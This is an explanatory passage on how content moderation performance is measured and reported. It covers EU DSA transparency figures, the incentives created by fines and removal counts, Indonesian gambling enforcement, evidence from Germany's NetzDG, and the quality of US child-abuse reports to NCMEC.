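This partly answers a complaint by Davy, a former user-safety data scientist at the design company Canva. He argues that the DSA mostly collects counts, such as removals and appeals, which cannot show whether decisions were right. In 2020, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the law's final list closely resembles the one in that question. Davy calls the accuracy figures published before the harmonized reports "essentially meaningless".

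Companies have long been able to report their errors better. In 2019, a group of experts that Facebook had commissioned asked it to publish precision and recall. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, although it already used them internally. The company, now Meta, has since begun to publish its own estimate of its precision worldwide.

### What eight platforms reported

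The first reports under the templates covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected them from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The table gives the platforms' overall figures for automated moderation, rounded to three decimals. The last column is calculated from the other three, as explained below.

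| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.730 | At most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.870 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.930 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.950 | Impossible (145%) |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
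| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.002 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 1.000 | About 59% |

The figures show that the platforms did not measure the same thing, so X may not have the best automated moderation, or YouTube and Facebook the worst, although it appears so at first.

If a platform calculates accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) from one set of posts, the three figures determine what share of that set was violating:

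share violating = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of errors per violating post, with misses as the first term and wrongful removals as the second. For TikTok, this gives 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), so about 96% of the posts behind its figures were violating. On a live platform, usually well under 1% of posts are violating, so TikTok cannot have calculated these figures from a random sample of everything people posted.

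The results for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content are consistent with a realistic mix of posts. Facebook and Instagram reported an accuracy of 1, which the calculation treats as rounded up from at least 0.995. The results for X, Pinterest and TikTok would require sets in which most items broke the rules, such as posts that the platform had already flagged or removed. No single set of posts could produce Snapchat's figures, because with that precision and recall its accuracy would have to be at least 0.89. Snapchat may have averaged its figures over different countries or calculated them from different sets.

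### Where the unusual figures come from

Social Media Today (2026) reports, from TikTok's own account, that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct. TikTok entered the same two numbers as recall and precision, so its recall figure appears to be the share of the violations it acted on that software handled alone. That share leaves out violations that nobody found, which recall is supposed to count.

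Suppose 1,000 violating posts appear on a platform, software removes 469, and moderators remove another 31. The share of removals made by software is 469 out of 500, or 93.8%. The software's recall is 469 out of 1,000, or 46.9%. The platform could report either figure as "recall", and a reader of the template could not tell which one it had used.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015 for user content is puzzling in the opposite way. Taken literally, it means that software caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms. If software alone made half of those decisions, that recall would mean YouTube had about 8.6 billion violating items in the EU in six months, which is hard to believe.

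YouTube may have counted something unusual in the denominator. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube reported ranges instead of averages in its data on automation, so the single figure may stand for a range. Its recall for advertisements was 0.9996, and a difference in quality between two systems run by the same company could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

Facebook's recall of 0.52 may be one of the more honestly measured figures, though it looks poor beside these. It implies that the company counted violations its software had missed, and it is consistent with a realistic base rate. If so, Facebook has told regulators that its automation misses nearly half of the violations it should catch. Teams need a figure like this to protect users, but they have every reason to choose a denominator like TikTok's if they only want their report to look good.

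### Why the columns cannot be compared

Precision also depends on the mix of posts. X's figures imply that its software wrongly flagged about 0.6% of harmless items in a set where three-quarters were violating. If it made errors at the same rates on a platform where 0.5% of posts were violating, its precision would fall from 99.8% to about 46%. Its actual precision there would probably be higher, because harmless posts in a set of flagged content are harder to judge than ordinary ones. Still, X's 99.8% precision does not show that its automation is more precise than Facebook's, at 96%.

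Each platform also judges posts by its own definitions. A network that defines harassment narrowly can have high recall because it doesn't count most of what its users would call harassment. Most of the eight platforms reported no own-initiative actions against content because it was illegal, and X stated that it takes none. Their figures therefore mostly measure how well software enforces company rules, and are of little use for estimating how much illegal content it misses.

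The breakdown by language is also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts. In a country with several languages, a national average can hide a model's poor performance in one of them.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and an automatic check of every report before publication. They mean a check of formatting, but it could also cover arithmetic, which would have led it to reject Snapchat's three figures. Each figure also needs a note on which posts the platform sampled, how many it labelled and by what standard. Without that, a regulator cannot tell whether a platform reporting 94% recall searched for the posts it missed.

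### Complaints and samples give different answers

Some platforms have relied on users' appeals to find errors. In its first DSA report, TikTok (2023) called the outcomes of appeals against automatic removals the relevant measure of how well its automation worked. Appeals are easy to count, but few people appeal, and those who do are not a random sample.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 10,000 of the removals are wrong, so its precision is 90%. Of the 10,000 people wrongly affected, 800 appeal, and the platform restores 720 of their posts. Another 1,600 people appeal although their posts did break the rules, and the platform rejects those appeals. The same events can then support three different figures:

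- The platform reversed 720 of 100,000 removals, which suggests a precision of 99.3%.
- It reversed 720 of 2,400 appealed removals, which suggests a precision of 70%.
- If reviewers check a random sample of 1,000 removals, they will find about 100 errors, which correctly suggests 90%.

Dividing reversals by all removals leaves out the errors that nobody appealed. Dividing them by appeals exaggerates the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. A widely reported EU figure uses the second calculation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years. That rate applies only to appealed decisions, not to all moderation decisions, but the almost 50 million reversals do mean that platforms wrongly restricted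 a great many people.

Appeals can still warn of a change. Davy looked at Meta's data for late 2024, when the company's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled in a quarter to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals rose, but it doesn't show by how much, because people and groups differ in their willingness to appeal. Appeals also can't measure recall, since the author of a threat that stays up has nothing to appeal against. The target can report the threat, but many targets don't.

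TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy rate of 99.1% for the second half of 2024, and the company reported 99.2% for the first half of 2025. For the next six months, under the templates, it reported an accuracy of 91.8% and a precision of 97.6%. If the older figure meant the share of automatic decisions that were right, it is comparable to the new precision figure, and the error rate would have tripled from 0.8% to 2.4% in one reporting period. TikTok probably changed what it counted, which is a likelier explanation than a sudden drop in quality.

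### Mismatches with the EU's database

Platforms send a statement of reasons to the EU's public database for each decision, and these statements should match the totals in their reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the ability to compare the two as a benefit of the new report templates, which use the same categories as the database. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms.

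| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
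| YouTube, advertisements | 48.3 million | 49.0 million |

YouTube's report lists about 176 times as many actions on user content as the database does, but the totals for advertisements are nearly equal in the two sources. The database can have the higher total for actions that followed users' notices of illegal content. Snapchat listed about 1.76 million of these in the database and 2,961 in its report.

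The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as manual, even though it had apparently decided almost every case on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. These labels affect the accuracy figures, which the DSA requires only for automated moderation. If a platform classifies the same decisions differently in two places, outsiders cannot tell which decisions its accuracy figures cover.

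Many statements also arrived late. X took a median of 30.9 days to submit them and TikTok 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs on the same day. Trujillo and colleagues rated X's database entries worst of the eight, at 1 out of 5, but gave its reports 4.67, the same as Facebook's and Instagram's. The researchers suspect that separate teams at X handle the entries and the reports.

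Even basic totals can be wrong. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents, although Google had said that such figures should generally not exceed the number of residents and businesses combined. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) corrected an earlier count of child sexual abuse notices on Google Maps from 0 to 107. Google attributed the mistake to an error in how it had set up its reporting.

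### The first half of 2026

The large platforms published a second round of reports under the templates in August 2026, covering January to June. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a report from WhatsApp Channels for the first time. With two reports in the same format, outsiders can begin to follow a platform over time, as long as it hasn't changed its method.

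Counts of removals are a poor guide to such changes. TikTok reported removing about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025 and 112 million in the second half. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026), the later total included comments for the first time, so TikTok did not necessarily become four times as strict. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 7% fewer than in the previous six months, although TikTok had 6% more users. The platform may have had less violating content, or TikTok may have missed more of it. Telling these apart would require an estimate of recall or prevalence.

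Software made 94.1% of those removals without human review, up from 93.8%. If TikTok again reports this share as its recall, its recall will appear to have improved. But the share also rises when people remove less, so a platform could raise its "recall" by dismissing the moderators who find what the software misses. TikTok now has 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, although it added 64 in the latest six months.

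## How counts and fines change what a model catches

Removal totals like TikTok's are a poor measure of how well a platform protects people, but companies know that governments and newspapers still quote them. A company that expects a fine for the posts it leaves up, or credit for the number it takes down, has a reason to move its thresholds and reassign its reviewers even when the posts are no more harmful than before. The cost rule for thresholds can show how far, and in which direction, each of these incentives would move a threshold.

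### Fines, rewards and targets in the cost rule

Under the rule, a platform removes a post when the probability p that it violates policy is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a wrongful removal and C_FN is the cost of a miss. A fine for misses raises C_FN by the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator will impose it. If the fine is $29,000 and the regulator imposes it for one missed post in 1,000, each miss costs the company an extra $29 on average.

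A reward changes the rule in another way. Suppose every removal brings the company a benefit r, such as a bigger total in its next report, whether or not the removal was right. Removing a post then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP − r, while leaving it up still costs p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ (C_FP − r) / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold falls as r grows. Once r reaches C_FP, the threshold is zero and the company does best by removing everything. If only correct removals earned the reward, r would add to C_FN, as a fine does.

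A precision target limits the share of removals that are wrong, but it assigns no weight to either wrong removals or missed violations. A company that only has to show that its removals are correct can choose to remove posts only when they are at least 95% likely to break the rules, however dangerous they may be.

The table applies each pressure to the weights from the earlier invented example, which were 10 for a wrongful removal, 1 for a missed nude photograph and 50 for a missed veiled threat.

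| Pressure on the company | Threshold for nude photographs | Threshold for veiled threats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Expected fine of 50 for each missed post | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Reward of 5 for each removal | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Every removal at least 95% likely to be correct | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The fine and the reward both lower the thresholds, and the precision target raises them. The precision target hardly affects nude photographs, because the platform was already cautious about them, but it raises the threshold for veiled threats from 0.17 to 0.95. Few veiled threats score that high, so the platform still catches blatant cases but stops catching most of the others.

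Because the fine is the same for every missed post, it makes the two kinds of miss look more alike. Without it, missing a threat is 50 times as bad as missing a nude photograph. With it, the totals are 100 and 51, so missing the threat is only about twice as bad. The company would remove pictures that are probably harmless, and it would have much less reason to send its reviewers to the threats first. A regulator can avoid this by making the fine proportional to the harm.

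Most published precision figures are averages over all removals, and a company can raise that average without making fewer mistakes. At Setting B, the lower threshold in the earlier example, the platform made 53,950 removals a day and 9,950 of them were wrong, a precision of 81.6%. If it also removed 100,000 obvious spam posts a day, its precision would rise to 93.5%, but it would still wrongly remove the same 9,950 posts. Meta put its worldwide precision for the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Those averages do not show whether the mistakes are spread evenly or fall mostly on a few kinds of speech.

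### What an hour of a reviewer's time produces

Counts also affect how the company's reviewers spend their time. In the invented example below, a reviewer can work through a queue of blatant posts or a queue of borderline ones. The borderline queue has the same share of violating posts as the uncertain band in the earlier example, but here all of those violations are borderline.

| | Blatant queue | Borderline queue |
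|---|---|---|
| Time per post | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Posts reviewed in an hour | 360 | 30 |
| Share that are violating | 95% | 45.6% |
| Removals in an hour | 342 | 13.7 |
| Harm prevented in an hour | 342 | 684 |

A manager who moved the whole team from the borderline queue to the blatant queue could report 25 times as many removals for the same hours of work. But if each borderline violation counts as 50 times as harmful as a blatant one, the team would prevent half as much harm.

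The blatant queue compares even worse if software could have removed those posts by itself. The reviewer would then affect only the 18 harmless posts an hour that the software would have removed by mistake. Sparing the people who posted them is worthwhile, but it doesn't appear in a count of removals.

Twitter's enforcement in 2022 followed a similar pattern. Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample of tweets after five months and found that only 20.4% of the hateful ones had disappeared. After they controlled for differences between tweets and between authors, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. The difference was close to zero for hate speech, whether or not it was violent. Yet in its last transparency report before its change of ownership, Twitter had presented hate speech as one of the categories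 it acted on most.

The audit cannot show why. Some users delete their own tweets, and scams and adult content may be easier for software to recognize. The company may also have cared more about scams for commercial reasons. But the result is what one would expect from a system focused on content that takes little effort to remove.

### Keller's argument about measurement

Keller (2024), in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, argues that laws such as the DSA are turning moderation into a compliance function, like those that keep banks within financial regulations. Keller, a former Google lawyer, works on platform regulation at Stanford. Banks and factories can sensibly do more than the law requires, because extra caution costs them only money. When a platform is too cautious about illegal speech, it silences people who have broken no law.

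Keller's argument about measurement starts from the business saying "what gets measured gets managed". Surgeons judged by how many of their operations succeed may avoid hard cases, and teachers may train pupils to pass tests. The danger is greater in moderation because people disagree about what success is. Professionals told Keller that they expect regulators to look at turnaround time, the time a platform takes to resolve a complaint, because it is easy to count and sounds neutral. A moderator under that pressure may favour rules that take one click to enforce over rules that need several. In the invented example, turnaround time would also favour the blatant queue, because a reviewer can close 12 blatant complaints in the time one borderline complaint takes.

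The categories in official forms may have a similar effect. When Keller wrote, a platform reporting a removal to the EU's database could choose "gender-based violence" as the reason, but the list had no category for violence based on sexual orientation. Staff could explain such a case in their own words, but picking a listed category was quicker. Keller suggests that platforms might in time adopt the regulator's categories as their own rules.

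Keller also reports that a moderator at a smaller platform told her the team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". This evidence is thin, because it comes from conversations with people who have reason to dislike the new paperwork. She doesn't claim that anyone has measured how much the paperwork has reduced safety.

The legal scholars Citron and Waldman make a related criticism, discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving* (2025). They argue that compliance professionals look for ways to satisfy the law when they should be looking for ways to make a platform safer, though they accept that the two could lead to the same answer. The article replies that self-governance had a poor record too, citing Meta's retreat from its own hate speech rules in 2025 as one example. Keller similarly accepts that the public can hold such large companies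 to account only if outsiders can see and understand how they decide, which requires standard procedures and records.

### Gambling content in Indonesia

Indonesia bans gambling and gambling advertising, and its communications ministry puts heavy pressure on platforms over both. According to Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance*, the ministry uses a system called SAMAN to order platforms to remove content within 4 to 24 hours. Platforms that don't comply risk a fine of up to 500 million rupiah (a little over $29,000) for each item, and the ministry can also block the whole service.

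Indonesian law also requires Meta to find and block gambling content itself. These automatic blocks have been so numerous that they dominate the company's worldwide figures for posts that it blocks in one country under local law:

| Period | Items restricted worldwide under local law |
|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | Over 84.6 million |
| January to June 2025 | 35 million |
| July to December 2025 | Over 27 million |

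Meta attributes the fall to fewer automatic blocks in Indonesia, which peaked in the first half of 2024. The figures exclude content the company removed under its own rules, according to Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law*.

Meta's *Indonesia* lists over 27 million items restricted in the country in the second half of 2025, so Indonesia accounted for nearly all of Meta's restrictions worldwide in that period. The vast majority were gambling items that Meta blocked automatically. Meta restricted only about 24,000 items, less than 0.1% of the total, for illegal gambling or the sale of regulated goods after reports from the ministry.

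Despite making 27 million blocks in six months, Meta received a "stern warning" from Indonesia's communications ministry. The minister, Meutya Hafid, had inspected Meta's Jakarta office on 4 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of Communication and Digital conducted inspection of Meta's Jakarta office* (2026). Reuters' *Indonesia gives Meta 'stern warning' over disinformation* (2026) reports that Meta, according to the ministry, had acted on only 28.47% of the gambling and disinformation content the ministry had flagged.

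Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. If Meta's 24,000 items were the 28.47% it acted on, the ministry would have flagged about 84,000 items, or 0.3% of the number that Meta blocked automatically. The two figures probably cover different requests and periods, so this comparison is rough. But it shows how a company can block tens of millions of items and still leave up most of what a regulator flags.

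The ministry's percentage is not a good measure of protection either, because it treats every flagged item as one that Meta should have restricted. Global Voices reports that in June 2025 several X accounts received notices that their posts criticizing the government broke Indonesian law. Watchdogs blame requests from the same ministry. A researcher quoted in the article says government bodies disagree with one another about what counts as "harmful content". A platform that acted on every request would score 100%, but it would remove political criticism as well as casino content.

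Reporters from the news agency AFP took a third approach and looked for gambling adverts that were still running. *Gambling ads target Indonesian Meta users despite ban* (ARY News, 2025) reports that they found dozens in Meta's public ad library between September and November 2025, a period for which Meta counted millions of automatic blocks. Some seemed to promote video games, and others offered advice on diabetes. One account ran 49 adverts under a headline about the health benefits of pomegranates. People who clicked on them landed on a betting site. Meta removed nearly two dozen adverts after AFP sent it a sample.

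A model that reads only the advert sees a harmless text about fruit, so these adverts were borderline cases for it even though the law on gambling is clear. To catch them, the system would have to follow the link or look at what else the account had published. The dozens of adverts show that the count of blocks leaves out promoters who had learned to avoid being blocked. They do not prove that Meta missed most of the gambling on its services, because the reporters searched for them rather than drawing a random sample.

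The fall from 84.6 million blocks to 27 million is therefore hard to interpret. There may have been less gambling content, Meta may have detected less of it, or promoters may have become better at hiding it. Later evidence doesn't suggest that the problem had gone away. Antara News' *Indonesia, Meta launch team to combat online gambling spam* (2026) reports that the ministry recorded a 128% surge in gambling comments over two weeks, compared with its findings for the first half of 2026. Bot networks were posting them under the accounts of celebrities and government agencies. Meta's regional policy director said promoters were altering keywords to escape automatic detection, and the company and the ministry set up a joint team.

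The ministry also publishes its own totals, announcing in September 2026 that it had blocked more than 8.8 million gambling sites and items (Metro TV, *Komdigi Blokir 8,8 Juta Lebih Situs dan Konten Judol*, 2026). Later that month the minister again pressed Meta to respond faster (Ramadhoni, *Menkomdigi Desak Meta Percepat Penonaktifan Akun Anak hingga Responsif Berantas Judol*, 2026).

Either side could measure whether Indonesians see less gambling content by sampling views at random every month, following the links and publishing the share that lead to a betting site. That figure would include disguised adverts, and blocking more copies of easily detected ones would not improve it.

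### The proactive rate

Companies often report how much violating content they find before any user complains. This is the proactive rate:

proactive rate = items the platform found first / all items it acted on

Meta says it removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025 and took down 92% of them before anyone reported them. Both figures cover only the adverts Meta acted on, so they don't show how many scam adverts it never removed. Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech in 2021 also left out the content it never acted on.

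The proactive rate can also fall when a platform gets better at removing harmful posts. Suppose users post 1,000 threats. Software removes 190 of them, and reviewers remove 10 more after complaints, so the proactive rate is 95%. The company then hires enough reviewers to handle the complaints, and they remove 110 threats instead of 10. The platform now removes 300 threats instead of 200, but its proactive rate has dropped to 63%. The rate would be 100% if the company ignored every complaint.

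Blatant content raises the rate further. If the original platform also reported 800 pieces of spam in the same category, all found by software, its rate would rise from 95% to 99% even though it removed no more threats.

A high proactive rate doesn't mean that the platform acted before anyone saw the content, either. A scam advert can run for days without a complaint because its victims don't yet know they are victims. The rate still has some use for harms such as fake intimate images, where it matters whether the person in the picture had to find and report it herself. Publishing an estimate of recall alongside the rate helps readers interpret it.

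### Whether Germany's fines led to over-removal

The cost rule predicts that a fine for misses will cause more wrongful removals. Researchers have looked for that effect in Germany, where from January 2018 the NetzDG allowed fines of up to €50 million on large platforms that failed to remove illegal content promptly. A direct test would ask lawyers which posts in a sample of complaints were illegal and compare their answers with what each platform did. The German government said in its September 2020 evaluation that it lacked the data to judge the quality of the platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. Researchers have had to use less direct methods.

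The strongest-looking evidence of over-removal comes from *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), a report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free speech. The researchers chose 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to media outlets and politicians in Germany, France and Sweden. For two weeks in each country in June and July 2023, their software checked the comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones disappeared. Of the 1,276,731 comments it collected, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts from each country then judged random samples of 1,000 deleted comments, except in Sweden, where they judged all of them because there were only about 800 on each platform.

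| | Share of comments that disappeared | Share of the deleted sample that was legal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% |

In every sample, more than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, without insults or hatred. The think tank suggests that the German figures may be so high because platforms remove too much to avoid fines, and that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal.

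The data support much less than that. A comment can disappear because its author, the page owner or the platform deletes it, and the researchers could not tell which had happened. As a sign that Meta is very active, the report cites its proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found itself. That rate was between 88.8% and 94.8%, but it leaves out everything that authors and page owners deleted.

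A legal comment may also break a platform's own rules. Spam made up 29.5% of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages, and few users would want it back. The comparison between countries is also weak, as the report acknowledges. The pages differed, and the French sample covered the days after police killed a 17-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, when the debate was unusually bitter. German Facebook pages lost a smaller share of their comments than French ones, even though only the German pages were subject to the NetzDG. The experts read only deleted comments and had no estimate of how many illegal ones stayed up, so the study cannot show whether deleting legal comments or missing illegal ones is the bigger problem.

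In *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021) looked for indirect signs of over-removal in the reports that the NetzDG required Facebook, YouTube and Twitter to publish. The first was the share of deletions that a platform justified by its own terms instead of by the NetzDG. A platform that feared fines could write terms that covered everything in the criminal code and more, check posts against those first, and delete most of them without deciding whether they were illegal. The second was how quickly platforms deleted posts after a complaint, and the third was the absence of fines for failing to delete. All three are consistent with over-removal, but they could have other explanations. Quick deletions may be correct if most of the posts are blatantly illegal, and there may have been no fines only because the authorities made little effort to enforce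 the law.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied whether the law made tweets less toxic. They collected every surviving tweet containing the word "refugee" and scored its toxicity with software. They then compared the change in toxicity after the law took effect between users whose earlier tweets had been among the most toxic and other users. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that toxicity would have changed in the same way in both groups without the law. Toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users. It fell by about 5% in a second comparison, which used followers of the far-right party AfD in place of the most toxic users.

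The 5% may be the safer figure because the choice of AfD followers doesn't depend on past tweets. People chosen for their extreme past tweets would probably have tweeted somewhat more mildly later anyway.

The law also seems to have reduced violence offline. Attacks on refugees fell slightly more in towns with more AfD followers on Facebook, by about an extra 1% for each standard deviation in followers per head. The fall was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators as for attacks with one, which suggests that the law made group attacks harder to organize. A separate comparison with other countries put the reduction at roughly 250 hate crimes a year.

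Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that people had begun to avoid controversial politics or to complain more about censorship. That is reassuring, but the researchers saw only the tweets that survived, so their data would not include lawful tweets that Twitter deleted by mistake. They say that a full assessment would have to include any damage to free speech, which is harder to measure. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, a later summary, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán note that the long-term effects on self-censorship are still an open question, and that they found in other work that deleting toxic posts can distort a debate as much as deleting whole topics.

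In their audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that in September 2022, while the NetzDG was in force, the platform removed German hate speech no more often than hate speech in languages with no comparable law. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, because the law may have discouraged people from posting hatred, or its effect may have faded after 2018. The audit also used Twitter's definition of hate speech, which differs from the one in German criminal law.

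A simpler explanation for the weak effect on removals is that the expected fine was small. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the authorities punished platforms for faulty reporting and procedures, not for leaving illegal posts up. Facebook's €2 million fine in 2019 was for under-reporting complaints. The EU's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was also for breaking transparency rules. Regulators can more easily prove that a report is incomplete than that a platform has systematically misjudged borderline posts.

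Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter could have prevented 80% of users' exposure to German hate speech for about $21 million a year, mostly by paying people to review the posts that software ranked highest. The maximum NetzDG fine was €50 million. If a euro is worth about a dollar, a company that cared only about money would hire those reviewers if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was at least 42% a year. For English, they put the cost at 1.3% of the company's revenue, against a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act, so a 13% chance of that fine would be enough. They regard these costs as upper limits, so the chances needed would be lower.

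The German evidence thus leaves the size of the over-removal problem unknown, but it suggests that a law can reduce hatred without driving political discussion off a platform. Müller and Schwarz (2025) conclude in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that governments should base moderation duties on existing laws and keep the rules clear and narrow.

### The case for counting

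Defenders of counts have good reasons. A regulator can check a count easily, without first agreeing with the platform about what a veiled threat is. Counts also make it hard for a company to hide that it removes almost nothing. They can therefore set a minimum level of effort, and a company that falls below it can be expected to explain why.

Blatant content also hurts people. A fake investment advert is often obvious to a trained reviewer, but it can still cost someone their savings. The invented reviewer prevents more harm on the blatant queue if a borderline violation does less than 25 times the harm of a blatant one. That could easily be true if the blatant posts are scams and the borderline ones are rude jokes. In such cases, the work that produces a high count may also protect users well.

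A minimum number of removals becomes a serious problem when it turns into a target that rewards every additional removal. Suppose a team has 100 reviewer-hours a week, and a regulator expects at least 10,000 removals. The team can meet that minimum by spending about 29 hours on the blatant queue and the other 71 on borderline posts. It would prevent about 58,400 units of harm, 15% less than if it had spent all its time on borderline posts. If the company instead paid a bonus for each removal, the team would earn the most by spending all 100 hours on the blatant queue. It would report 34,200 removals, more than three times the minimum, but prevent only 34,200 units of harm.

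## Reports to police and the cost of low-quality volume

When a police officer spends an hour on a useless report, the officer has an hour less for other cases, and the platform that sent the report doesn't bear that loss. In the United States, platforms send millions of reports a year about the sexual abuse of children. Some have saved children, but many others give the police nothing to act on.

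### The CyberTipline and its penalties

American platforms that become aware of child sexual abuse images or videos must report them to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. Since 2024, platforms have also had to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect or the child is, then passes the report to the police there. Many reports about cases in the United States go to 61 regional task forces, which investigate them, hand them to local police or close them.

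NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. Just over 300 companies sent nearly all of them, and five companies sent more than 75%. About 77% of all reports concerned users outside the United States.

The U.S. Code allows fines for a company that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report. The limit for a first failure is $850,000 if the company has at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 if it has fewer. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the limits rise to $1 million and $850,000 for repeated failures. Companies face no matching fine for mistaken, empty or duplicate reports. Staca Shehan, a vice-president of NCMEC, told a Senate subcommittee that the law doesn't require platforms to look for abuse or to send timely, substantive information about it (*Testimony of Staca Shehan*, 2026).

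In the cost rule for thresholds, such a fine adds to the cost of a miss, while NCMEC, the police and anyone wrongly reported bear the burden of a useless report. The fine applies only to abuse the company knows about, so it gives a company no reason to search. But once software has flagged something, the cheapest way to comply is to send a short automatic report. NCMEC's *Reporting by Online Platforms* notes that automated reports cost companies little compared with reports that a moderator or lawyer has reviewed.

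Companies can also gain credit for sending many reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) quotes a letter in which NCMEC complained that many companies "regularly tout" the number of reports they send without disclosing that millions lack basic information.

### Why officers cannot rank the reports

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, drew on interviews with 66 people who worked with the system, including police officers, prosecutors, and staff of platforms and NCMEC. It found that officers had too many reports, but that their main difficulty was deciding which to investigate. Two reports might each describe a person who uploaded one illegal image. Investigating one might lead nowhere while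 investigating the other uncovers a person who is abusing a child, and an officer could not tell from the reports which to pursue.

According to estimates in the study, between 5% and 7.6% of American reports lead to an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8% of reports in his state in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images. Nobody knows how much higher these shares would be if police fully investigated every report.

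Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, illustrate the problem with an imagined detective who finds eight new reports one morning:

- Two concern users who each posted one old image. The children in the images are now adults and have had support. Reports like these usually lead nowhere but occasionally expose an active abuser.
- One contains a new video. After half an hour, the detective realizes that the suspect is the subject of an earlier report from another platform, which a local police force already has.
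- Three contain the same illegal meme, which people share as a bad joke. Closing them takes 15 minutes.
- One contains a file that nobody at the platform opened. The detective gets a search warrant and finds the same meme again.
- One contains a chat in which someone is extorting money from a local child, who needs help quickly.

The platforms could have prevented some of this work. The reporting form has a box for memes, and NCMEC marks reports as low priority when it is ticked, but many platforms leave it empty. Others leave out the IP address the user uploaded the file from. The study found that companies that send many reports don't necessarily send good ones.

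According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that officials need a warrant to open a reported file unless the platform had already viewed it. Other courts accept a match with a known image in place of viewing. Platforms often report such matches without opening the file, partly to spare their staff. Automatic reports can therefore require a warrant, which makes even correct ones slower to use. More files may arrive unopened as companies such as Meta move moderation to AI.

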